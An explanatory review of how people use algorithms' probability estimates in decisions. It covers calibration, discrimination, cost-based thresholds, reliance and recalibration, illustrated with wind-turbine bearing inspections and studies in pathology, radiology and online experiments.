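# How people use an algorithm's probabilities when they decide, in energy, medicine, image classification and the detection of false text

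## What an algorithm's probability tells a decision maker

In a growing number of jobs, a computer program estimates how likely something is and a person decides what to do about it. For example, a program might give a maintenance engineer the probability that a part is failing, or a pathologist the probability that a tumour is of a particular type. Researchers call this AI-assisted or human-AI decision making. They want to know whether the estimates are good and whether people use them well, since a person can follow a bad estimate or ignore a good one.

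Three experiments show the range of tasks studied. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists classified liver cancers as one of two types, with and without a model's help. In *AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems* (Shin, Han and Rhee, 2021), 54 technical inspectors looked for bearing faults in images from 138 wind turbines, also with and without assistance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether it helps to tell people where an AI tends to fail, with 225 online workers classifying hotel reviews, satellite images or birds.

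An inspector might photograph a bearing inside a turbine with an endoscope (a small camera on a flexible tube), and an algorithm might then return an 80% chance that the bearing is damaged. This kind of output is called a probabilistic prediction. The 80% describes a group of similar cases, because any single bearing is either damaged or sound. If the estimate is good, about 80 of every 100 bearings that receive this number turn out to be damaged when someone opens them up.

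### From score to label

The algorithm in this example is a classifier, a program that learns from past cases with known answers to sort new cases into classes. Many image classifiers are neural networks, whose last layer produces one raw number for each class. Suppose the numbers are 1.39 for "damaged" and 0 for "sound". A standard formula, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each number, which gives about 4 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The probability of "damaged" is therefore 4/5, the 80% in the example.

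Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the softmax squeezes the raw numbers into the range from 0 to 1 without making them match actual frequencies. The output looks like a probability, but nothing in this step compares it with real bearings.

A designer turns the number into a label by picking a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, every bearing above 50% is labeled "damaged" and every bearing below it "sound". If the display shows only the label, a bearing at 51% looks the same as one at 99% and the opposite of one at 49%. A crew with time for ten repairs and forty bearings marked "damaged" cannot tell from the labels which ten to repair. One remedy is to print a confidence score next to the label, which is the probability the algorithm gives to its suggested answer. The score is 80% for this bearing, and 90% for a bearing labeled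 "sound" because it has a 10% chance of damage.

The threshold also settles which errors the labels contain. Imagine 1,000 bearings and an algorithm that only ever outputs three values:

| Probability of damage | Bearings | Actually damaged | Actually sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 665 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags only the top row. It catches 80 of the 175 damaged bearings, so the sensitivity, the share of damaged bearings labelled "damaged", is 46%. It correctly clears 805 of the 825 sound bearings, and this share, the specificity, is 98%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 without changing the algorithm also flags the middle row, which raises sensitivity to 80% and reduces specificity to 81%.

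### Calibration and discrimination

The probabilities in the table are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. Of the bearings given a 30% probability of damage, 30% are damaged, and the same holds in the other rows. Hullman and colleagues state the general condition that, for any value b, the predicted class is correct in b × 100% of the cases to which a model gives probability b.

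Discrimination is a different property. It is how well the scores separate cases of one class from cases of another. Its usual measure is the C-statistic, which equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when the outcome is yes-or-no. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that the C-statistic is calculated by pairing every case that has the outcome with every case that doesn't, then counting the share of pairs in which the case with the outcome has the higher probability. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

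A forecast can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If 30 of 100 bearings are damaged, a forecaster who knows only this overall rate gives every bearing a 30% probability of damage. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so a crew can't use them to decide which bearings to open first. A second forecaster gives 20% to each damaged bearing and 10% to each sound one. This ranks the bearings perfectly, but the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because all the bearings at 20% are damaged and none of those at 10% are. A threshold of 0.5 would label all 30 damaged bearings "sound". The second forecaster's error is easier to correct, because anyone with records of past cases could learn to read 20% as "certainly damaged" and 10% as "certainly sound". Reinterpreting the first forecaster's 30% can't identify the damaged bearings, because every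 bearing has the same probability.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million British patients. The models had similar discrimination, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a doctor using QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and a doctor using NICE Framingham would select 206, many of whom would have a risk below that threshold.

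Models developed with artificial intelligence can have the same problem as older statistical models. The five models of deep vein thrombosis in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* had similar AUCs, from 0.81 to 0.84, but one model overestimated the probabilities in part of the range and another underestimated them.

### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and the right one depends on what the errors cost. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, which is what the operator loses by opening up a sound bearing instead of leaving it alone. Write M for the cost of a miss, the loss from leaving a damaged bearing in service instead of repairing it. If the probability of damage is p, acting risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and waiting risks p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

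p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a needless repair visit costs €10,000 and a missed fault €40,000. The threshold for acting is then 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. For the bearing at 80%, the expected loss is €2,000 from acting and €32,000 from waiting, so the operator should open it. The operator should also open the bearings at 30%, even though each is probably sound, because the expected loss is €7,000 from acting and €12,000 from waiting. At 5%, the expected loss is €9,500 from acting and €2,000 from waiting, so the bearing stays closed.

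Over the 1,000 bearings in the table, a threshold of 0.5 leads to 20 false alarms and 95 misses and costs €4.0 million. A threshold of 0.2 leads to 160 false alarms and 35 misses and costs €3.0 million. Lowering the threshold reduces accuracy from 88.5% to 80.5% but saves the operator €1.0 million, because the extra mistakes are false alarms, which cost less than misses. Scoring participants in an experiment by accuracy alone treats the two errors as equally bad, as if F equaled M, which makes the threshold 0.5. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, the threshold is 0.9 and even the 80% bearing should stay in service.

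Hullman and colleagues give a medical example. A doctor looks at a photograph of a patient's skin and thinks psoriasis is the more likely explanation, but melanoma is possible. If delaying a melanoma test would be harmful enough, the doctor may do better to follow up as though it were melanoma.

This is the main practical argument for showing people the probability. A label alone depends on a threshold, which reflects either someone's view of the costs or a designer's decision to leave it at 0.5. A user who sees a calibrated probability can apply their own costs. They can also notice that a case is close to the threshold and, instead of acting or waiting, take another photograph, for example. These benefits depend on calibration. If only 15% of the bearings given a 30% probability of damage were damaged, an operator following the rule above would spend €8,500 per bearing to avoid an expected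 loss of €6,000.

### Following and overriding

The person described so far calculates perfectly, but real people follow an algorithm on some cases and overrule it on others. The degree to which their decisions follow its output is called reliance, which is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the two can differ, since someone may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it.

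With the algorithm either right or wrong and the person either following or overriding, there are four combinations.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | Correct reliance on the algorithm | Under-reliance |
| Algorithm wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance means following the algorithm when one's own judgement would have been better, and under-reliance means departing from it when following it would have been better. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance slightly more widely, as accepting any incorrect advice. Their definition includes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway, so following the advice did no extra harm.

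*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) looks only at cases where the person's first answer and the algorithm's advice disagree and one of them is right. It computes two rates. Relative positive AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when it is right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own right answer when the advice is wrong. Neither rate is much use alone, since a person who always accepts the advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance.

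An example with 100 images shows how these rates affect accuracy. Suppose the algorithm is right on 85 images, the inspector working alone is right on 80, and both are wrong on 5. They then agree on 75 images, 70 of them correctly, and disagree on 25. The algorithm is right in 15 of the disagreements and the inspector in 10. If the inspector leaves the agreed answers alone, switches to the algorithm's answer in 12 of the 15 and holds firm in 4 of the 10, the final score is 70 + 12 + 4 = 86, better than the algorithm's 85 and the inspector's 80. When a person and an algorithm together are more accurate than either alone, the result is called complementarity. It is fragile here, because if the inspector holds firm in only 2 of the 10, the score drops to 84, and the operator would have done better to let the algorithm decide every case.

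The inspector would reach 95 with perfect choices and 85 by always accepting the algorithm's advice. A person working with a more accurate algorithm therefore has to override it in the right cases to achieve complementarity. That requires the person and the algorithm to make different mistakes, perhaps because the inspector has heard the turbine running and the algorithm has only the photograph. The person also needs some sign of which cases to doubt, such as a calibrated confidence score, since advice given with 60% confidence is wrong far more often than advice given with 99%.

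Appropriate reliance on an algorithm is better defined by likelihood than by outcomes. Cabrera and colleagues ask that people use the output when it is most likely correct and override it when it is most likely incorrect. A stricter definition, which Raees and Papangelis report from earlier work, requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The stricter definition can count the best available decision as a mistake. Suppose an inspector has 100 bearings, each with a well-calibrated 80% probability of damage, and no other information. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best policy is to treat all 100 as damaged. About 20 will turn out to be undamaged, and judged by outcomes the inspector "over-relied" on the algorithm for those, even though there was no way to know which they were. Hullman and colleagues raise this as a general objection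 to grading decisions by how things turned out. Researchers still disagree about what appropriate reliance means, and the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed divide among three views of it.

### What the participants saw

Experiments on reliance also differ in what they show people, even when they all call the treatment "AI assistance". In the study by Kiani and colleagues, pathologists selected and uploaded a patch of each slide, then saw the model's probability for each of the two cancers and a heatmap of the image regions most consistent with each diagnosis. The researchers applied a 0.5 threshold only to score the model on its own, so each pathologist could treat a probability of 55% differently from one of 95%.

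Participants in the study by Cabrera and colleagues saw a suggested label and a statement that the AI was 90% accurate overall, but no probability for the individual case. Some also saw behaviour descriptions, which state how the AI performs on a particular kind of case, for instance that it is 20% accurate for "this type of instance". An overall accuracy rate has the same weakness as the flat 30% forecast, because even when it is true, people can't use it to tell which labels to doubt. Behaviour descriptions partly fill this gap by showing how the AI performs on particular groups of cases.

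The text task in that study used reviews of Chicago hotels, 800 truthful ones from sites such as TripAdvisor and 800 deceptive ones that paid online workers had made up. Participants judged whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. People sometimes loosely describe this as spotting fake news, but it is very different from checking a politician's claim against the public record.

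## Checking the probability before anyone sees it

The cost rule for opening a bearing only works if the algorithm's probabilities match how often bearings are damaged. The softmax doesn't guarantee that, so someone has to compare the probabilities with outcomes before an inspector sees them. The comparison needs cases with known answers that weren't used in training, because a model can fit the quirks of its training cases and look more reliable on them than it is. The cases should also come from where the algorithm will be used, with the same kind of turbine, the same camera and the same mix of undamaged and damaged bearings.

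Finding out the true outcomes can be the hard part. If a crew opens only the bearings with high probabilities, the low probabilities go unchecked. To check those, the crew also has to open a random sample of the other bearings or wait to see which ones fail.

### Expected calibration error

With the answers in hand, the checker sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence scores, for instance one group for every ten points. In each group, the gap is the difference between the average score and the share of labels that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, ignoring their direction, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

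ECE = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>k</sub> − confidence<sub>k</sub>|

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of cases in group k, and N is the total.

Suppose the check covers 200 bearings. The algorithm labels 100 of them with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, a gap of 0.15. It labels the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 65 right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

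An ECE of 0.10 doesn't show which scores are too high and which are too low. This algorithm is overconfident when its score is high and slightly underconfident when its score is low. An algorithm that got all 100 of the first group and 70 of the second right would have the same ECE, although its scores would be too low in both groups. The maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst group, differs between the two algorithms (0.15 against 0.10), but only the table of groups shows the direction of each gap.

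A group's average can also hide differences within it. The 100 labels at 90% might include 50 photographs from a new camera, with 45 right, and 50 from an old one, with 30 right. The score is calibrated for the new camera but 30 points too high for the old one. The ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. The algorithm was right on 140 of the 200 bearings, so printing 70% on every label would have brought its ECE to zero.

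The ECE also doesn't distinguish errors that change decisions from errors that don't. If an operator opens every bearing with a probability of damage above 20%, the operator will open it whether the algorithm gives 75% or 90%. But a smaller error, such as giving 15% instead of 25%, would keep the bearing closed.

Gaps can also arise by chance. Perfectly calibrated scores of 60% will often be right on 65 cases out of 100, so the gap in the second group may be luck, but a score of 90% that is right on only 75 out of 100 is almost certainly miscalibrated. Because the ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. Even a perfectly calibrated algorithm would have an average ECE of about 0.03 on these 200 bearings, and about 0.07 if each group held only 20. Comparing the ECE of two algorithms therefore makes little sense if they were checked on very different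 numbers of cases.

### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration changes the displayed probability without changing the algorithm. The simplest method, binning, replaces each group's score with the accuracy found in the check, so 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 65%. Many versions set the group boundaries so that each group has the same number of cases, which avoids groups with almost no data.

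Another common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before the softmax. For the bearing with raw numbers 1.39 and 0, dividing by 2 gives 0.695 and 0, which lowers the probability of damage from 80% to 67% without changing the label. The method needs few cases because it has only one constant to estimate, but it can only move all the scores towards 50% or all of them away from it. In the example with 200 bearings, a constant of 2 corrects 90% to 75% but also moves 60% to 55%, when the right figure was 65%.

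Whichever method the checker uses, the new scores need to be tested on fresh cases, because binning always removes the gaps on the old set. Neither method gives the algorithm new information about bearings. After binning, the inspector has scores of 75% and 65%, which are accurate as probabilities but do little to separate good labels from bad ones.

Small samples are one reason recalibration fails. Estimating a group's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 cases when the true value is near 75%, and halving that margin takes four times as many. At the 5-point margin, ten such groups would need nearly 3,000 bearings with known answers.

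Recalibration also fails when the population changes. Suppose half of the 1,000 bearings at a site are damaged. The algorithm gives an 80% probability of damage to 200 of the 500 damaged bearings and 50 of the 500 sound ones. Of those 250 bearings, 200 are damaged, so the 80% is correct. The operator then installs the algorithm at a newer site, where only 100 of 1,000 bearings are damaged. If damaged and sound bearings look the same as before, the algorithm gives 80% to 40 damaged bearings and 90 sound ones. Only 31% of the bearings marked 80% are now damaged, although the algorithm separates damaged from sound bearings as well as it did at the first site. An operator who knows the new damage rate can correct for it with the same arithmetic. If the camera or the type of bearing has also changed, the operator needs new cases to recalibrate.

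### What wrong confidence does to users

Miscalibration would matter less if people noticed it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. They asked 126 online participants to identify whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

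| Average confidence shown | How often participants adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced the benefit by about two fifths. Only 26% of the participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as such. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people the direction of the error and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters recognised the problem, but the AI's help improved their accuracy no more than before (8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one). They distrusted the AI's answers as well as its percentages, and so rejected more of its correct advice. Ten photographs may be too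 few to learn a better correction, but the warning was a poor replacement for recalibrating the scores.

A later experiment found a larger effect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants again answered first, then saw advice with high, medium or low confidence and could revise. The advice came from a script that was right on 10 puzzles. The researchers call the confidence calibrated on 8 puzzles, where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low. It was miscalibrated on 7, where right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high, and medium on the other 5.

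Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), while miscalibrated advice raised it by 2 points (0 to 4). The researchers also compared harmful with helpful responses using odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. Low confidence on correct advice did more damage than high confidence on wrong advice. When participants started with the right answer and received wrong advice, the ratio of following the advice to rejecting it was 0.14 with calibrated confidence and 0.46 with miscalibrated confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, the ratio of rejecting the advice to following it was 0.54 with calibrated confidence and 6.29 with miscalibrated confidence.

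These numbers overstate what an operator would gain from recalibration. Calibration usually describes how often advice given with a certain confidence is right, but Fregosi and colleagues judge each piece of advice after the fact. Advice with a well-calibrated confidence of 80% is wrong one time in five, yet this experiment counts a confident wrong answer as miscalibrated. The comparison is therefore between confidence that is higher when the advice is right and confidence that is higher when it is wrong, and no recalibration method can turn the second into the first. Everyone also received the same advice on each puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result, as the researchers acknowledge.

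*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* found a weaker pattern. Participants were right 40% of the time when wrong advice came with high confidence and 45% when it came with low confidence. The test of whether confidence changed the effect of the advice was just short of statistical significance (p = .066).

Miscalibrated scores worked better for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous, practised with a model that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only labels. Only the first group's own probabilities became better calibrated. Their error, measured with a squared version of the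 gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Well-calibrated scores for a model this accurate are mostly close to 0% or 100%, and novices who are right about 70% of the time already give too many extreme answers. Because the experiment measured learning, it doesn't support showing cautious scores to an inspector who is deciding about a bearing now. A training course might need a different display from the one used on the job.

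### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce confidence in two forms. The first is the probability a model computes for each possible next piece of text. Because a true statement can be worded in many ways, the probability of one wording doesn't translate directly into the chance that an answer is correct. The second is a statement such as "I am 90% sure", which the model writes when asked. It generates this statement in the same way as the rest of its answer, without comparing the 90% with a record of past answers.

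The check is the same as for bearings. The checker asks the model several hundred questions with known answers, requests its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and compares the percentages with the share of correct answers. If the model uses phrases such as "almost certainly", the checker can group the answers by phrase. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that some language models gave wrong answers with high confidence. Developers have since replaced those models. The check needs repeating whenever the model version or the way of asking changes, because earlier results don't carry over.

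Even a calibrated percentage may not determine how confident the user becomes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When calibrated scores still mislead

A calibrated score is right on average across the cases that receive it, but the inspector has already looked at the photograph and formed a view. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people whose confidence didn't match their accuracy relied on an AI wrongly more often, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) argues that calibrated scores can mislead even people whose own confidence is informative.

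One proof assumes that sensible people follow a monotone policy when they combine their own opinion with an algorithm's. This means that if an inspector would open a bearing at a given level of her own suspicion and a given probability from the algorithm, she would also open it if either were higher and everything else stayed the same. The proof shows that there are infinitely many situations in which the algorithm is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true frequency, yet every monotone policy is worse than the best possible one.

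An invented case shows how this can happen. Some bearings have hairline cracks that the algorithm detects and the inspector misses. Others have grease stains that alarm both of them, often for no reason. The 600 bearings divide as follows:

| | Algorithm gives 10% | Algorithm gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector not suspicious | 15 of 300 damaged (5%) | 80 of 100 damaged (80%) |
| Inspector suspicious | 25 of 100 damaged (25%) | 40 of 100 damaged (40%) |

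The algorithm is calibrated, since 40 of the 400 bearings it puts at 10% are damaged and 120 of the 200 it puts at 60%. The inspector's suspicion is informative too, because 33% of the bearings she suspects are damaged and 24% of the others. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to open only the bearings in the top right cell, which are at 60% and which she does not suspect. This gives 500 correct decisions, but no sensible person would guess a rule that leaves a bearing at 60% closed because she suspects damage. If she opens only the bearings that are at 60% and that she suspects, she makes 420 correct decisions, fewer than the 440 she would get by never opening any. The best monotone policy, meaning one in which a higher probability or her suspicion never counts against opening a bearing, is to follow the algorithm every time. This gives 480 correct decisions and makes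 her own inspection useless.

The remedy Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose is alignment between the two sets of confidence. Write h for the person's confidence that the bearing is damaged and b for the algorithm's. The algorithm is perfectly aligned with the person if

P(damaged | h, b) ≤ P(damaged | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Perfect alignment means that when the inspector and the algorithm are both at least as worried about one group of bearings as about another, damage is at least as common in the first group. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition. It is 0.40 in the table, because damage falls from 80% to 40% as the inspector becomes suspicious. With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal, and with a small alignment error, some monotone policy is close to optimal.

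A developer can achieve this by recalibrating separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a special case of multicalibration. In the example, a bearing at 60% would now appear as 80% to an inspector who isn't suspicious and 40% to one who is. Opening every bearing shown above 50% then gives the full 500 correct decisions. But the inspector must record her own view first, two inspectors may see different numbers for the same photograph, and the developer needs separate cases for each level of confidence.

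Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined whether this happens outside constructed examples, using existing data from 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People raised their confidence as the AI's confidence rose, whatever they had thought before, which fits the assumption of monotone policies. Alignment was nearly perfect for recognising cities, the only task in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and the researchers called for an experiment.

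In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, said how confident they were that a randomly picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could revise both answers. Each AI probability was used for two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so it was right on average.

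The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. One group saw a fair draw. A second saw a draw that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's probability. A third saw a draw tilted the other way, so that piles with fewer red cards than the AI's probability implied tended to show extra red ones. The maximum alignment error was 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively. When participants started with the wrong colour (the pile's minority colour), they ended with the right one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better aligned groups than in the third. An ordinary calibration check would have ranked the worst aligned group best, because its measured ECE was 0.036, against 0.055 with the fair draw and 0.090 with the exaggerated one.

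The 15 points may not all come from better alignment, because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group, which provides a more practical test, saw the same misleading cards as the third, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities for each level of the participants' own confidence. They did this using data from 302 of the 703 recruits, set aside for the purpose. Recalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of right final guesses rose by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when participants had started with the right colour and weak when they had started with the wrong one. The researchers expect a larger improvement from more data and finer grouping of the data, but they have not yet tested this.

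## Weighing the probability against one's own judgement

An inspector who thinks a bearing is 70% likely to be damaged, and then sees an algorithm's estimate of 80%, has to combine the two estimates into one. Probability theory gives the correct combined estimate, which depends on the information the inspector and the algorithm each used. Researchers compare people's final judgements with this estimate to tell whether people gave the algorithm too much weight or too little.

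### The benchmark

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability of damage divided by the probability of no damage. The algorithm's 80% is equivalent to odds of 80/20, or 4, and the inspector's 70% to odds of 70/30, or 2.33. If half of all bearings are damaged, so that the odds are even before anyone looks, and the inspector's evidence is independent of the algorithm's, the two odds can be multiplied. This gives 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33, or about 90%. The combined probability is higher than either estimate because two independent signs of damage are stronger evidence than one. If the inspector's estimate were 30% instead, the combined odds would be 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of about 63%.

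Counting bearings gives the same answers. Of 500 damaged and 500 sound bearings, the algorithm gives a probability of 80% to 400 damaged ones and 100 sound ones. The inspector listens for a grinding noise, which 70% of damaged bearings make and 30% of sound ones. On its own, a noise therefore makes damage 70% likely, and silence makes it 30% likely. If the noise is equally common whatever number the algorithm gives, the 500 bearings at 80% divide as follows:

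| Bearings the algorithm puts at 80% | Damaged | Sound | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector hears a noise | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| Inspector hears nothing | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| All | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Independence here means that within each group of bearings, damaged and undamaged, the noise is unrelated to the algorithm's probability. Across all 1,000 bearings, noises and high probabilities do go together, because damage causes both.

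When damage is rarer, the inspector also has to divide by the odds of damage before any inspection, because both opinions already include the overall damage rate and multiplying them counts it twice. If only 10% of bearings are damaged, the starting odds are 1/9, and combining the inspector's 30% with the algorithm's 80% gives odds of 0.43 × 4 × 9 = 15.4, or a probability of 94%. Her 30% now counts as evidence of damage because it is three times the usual rate.

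Now suppose there is no noise, and the inspector's 70% comes from a scratch in the photograph that the algorithm has already taken fully into account. The right answer is then 80%, because among the bearings the algorithm puts at 80%, the ones that worry her are damaged no more often than the others. It would still be 80% if her own estimate were 30%. Conversely, an inspector who has extracted everything useful from the photograph and has also listened to the turbine should stay at her own 70%.

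With the same two probabilities, the right answer can therefore be 90%, 80% or 70%, depending on what evidence the inspector and the algorithm each used. If the threshold for opening a bearing is 90%, the answer just reaches it when the inspector's evidence is independent, but not when the algorithm has already used that evidence. So no fixed rule, such as "give the algorithm twice the weight of your own view", can be right for every inspector and every kind of case.

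### How people read a stated probability

Before weighing a probability, a person has to decide what the number means. Someone who has seen many overconfident forecasts may read "80%" as "a bit better than even". Psychologists often describe such readings with the linear-in-log-odds rule. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. If c is the probability on the screen and v is the probability the person takes it to mean, the rule is

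ln(v / (1 − v)) = a + s × ln(c / (1 − c)).

The intercept a represents baseline trust, and raising it raises the person's reading of every stated probability. The slope s represents sensitivity to the stated probability. With a = 0 and s = 1, the person takes the probability at face value. With s = 0, the probability makes no difference, and with a negative slope, the person treats high confidence as a bad sign.

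Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, which means he halves the log-odds of the probability he is shown. An algorithm estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, which is odds of 4. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so the manager acts as if the odds were 2 and the chance 67%. To make him act on 80%, the algorithm would have to display 94%. The adjustment he makes in his head is mathematically the same as temperature scaling with a constant of 2.

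If the algorithm displays 94%, the number is no longer calibrated and misleads any colleague who takes it at face value. Xu and Dean also analyse a decision maker who knows that the algorithm adjusts its numbers to steer him and responds strategically. In their model, the algorithm can then convey only a rough range for the probability.

### Learning what the numbers mean

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn from experience to correct a miscalibrated score, which would reduce the need for developers to fix it. Their 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, a participant watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each correct judgement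 earned one cent.

The dots were a cover story. Every colour had the same number of dots, so watching them was no help, and participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in all four groups. The groups differed in the confidence that accompanied right and wrong answers:

| Confidence signal | Typical score when AI was right | Typical score when AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
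|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, participants did as well with the overconfident and underconfident signals as with the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the last ten trials.

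The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone with an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. In the group with the reversed signal, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group. The non-learners' estimated slope ended at about 0, so they had in effect stopped using the confidence signal, while the learners' slope reached −2.15.

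The researchers explained the learning by letting the intercept and slope of the linear-in-log-odds rule change after every trial. Participants began with an average intercept of 0.60 and an average slope of 0.69. With these values, a person reads a stated 50% as 65%, 80% as 83% and 20% as 41%. Such a person therefore starts out trusting the AI too much when its stated probability of being right is low.

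After each trial, the person in this model compares the outcome with what they expected and adjusts the intercept and slope by a fraction of the error. Suppose a new participant in the overconfident group sees 80%, reads it as 83%, and the AI turns out to be wrong, giving an error of −0.83. At that group's average learning rates, the intercept falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and the slope from 0.69 to 0.63, so the person reads the next 80% as 75%. Over many such steps, the average intercept fell to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose to 2.5 in the underconfident group. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements.

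People would learn less well from a real display than these results suggest. The researchers deliberately kept the confidence scores for right and wrong answers far apart, so that someone who knew the pattern could be right 97% of the time. Even the standard signal was not calibrated in the usual sense, because under the distributions they chose, an answer with a stated confidence of 70% was right more than 99% of the time. Participants mainly had to find a cut-off above which the AI was nearly always right, which is easier than learning that a stated 80% really means 65%.

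Participants also received immediate and complete feedback, whereas a wind-farm inspector may wait months for feedback or never get it. The participants had more practice than those in Li and colleagues' experiment with photographs of cities, where ten practice trials did not help.

Above all, participants had no usable evidence of their own, so the experiment shows how people learn to read a confidence score but not how they weigh it against their own judgement.

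### Radiologists with evidence of their own

Radiologists reading a chest X-ray have their own judgement to weigh against an algorithm's probability. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) paid 180 radiologists to assess past patients with and without an algorithm's probabilities. The latest version, published under the same title in August 2026, covers 227 radiologists and 324 patients.

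Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the algorithm's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad groups of abnormality, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

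Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. To find out how the algorithm changed a radiologist's judgement of a patient, the researchers needed her answer both with and without it. They had 33 radiologists assess the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that their memories of the patients would fade. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the algorithm and then with it.

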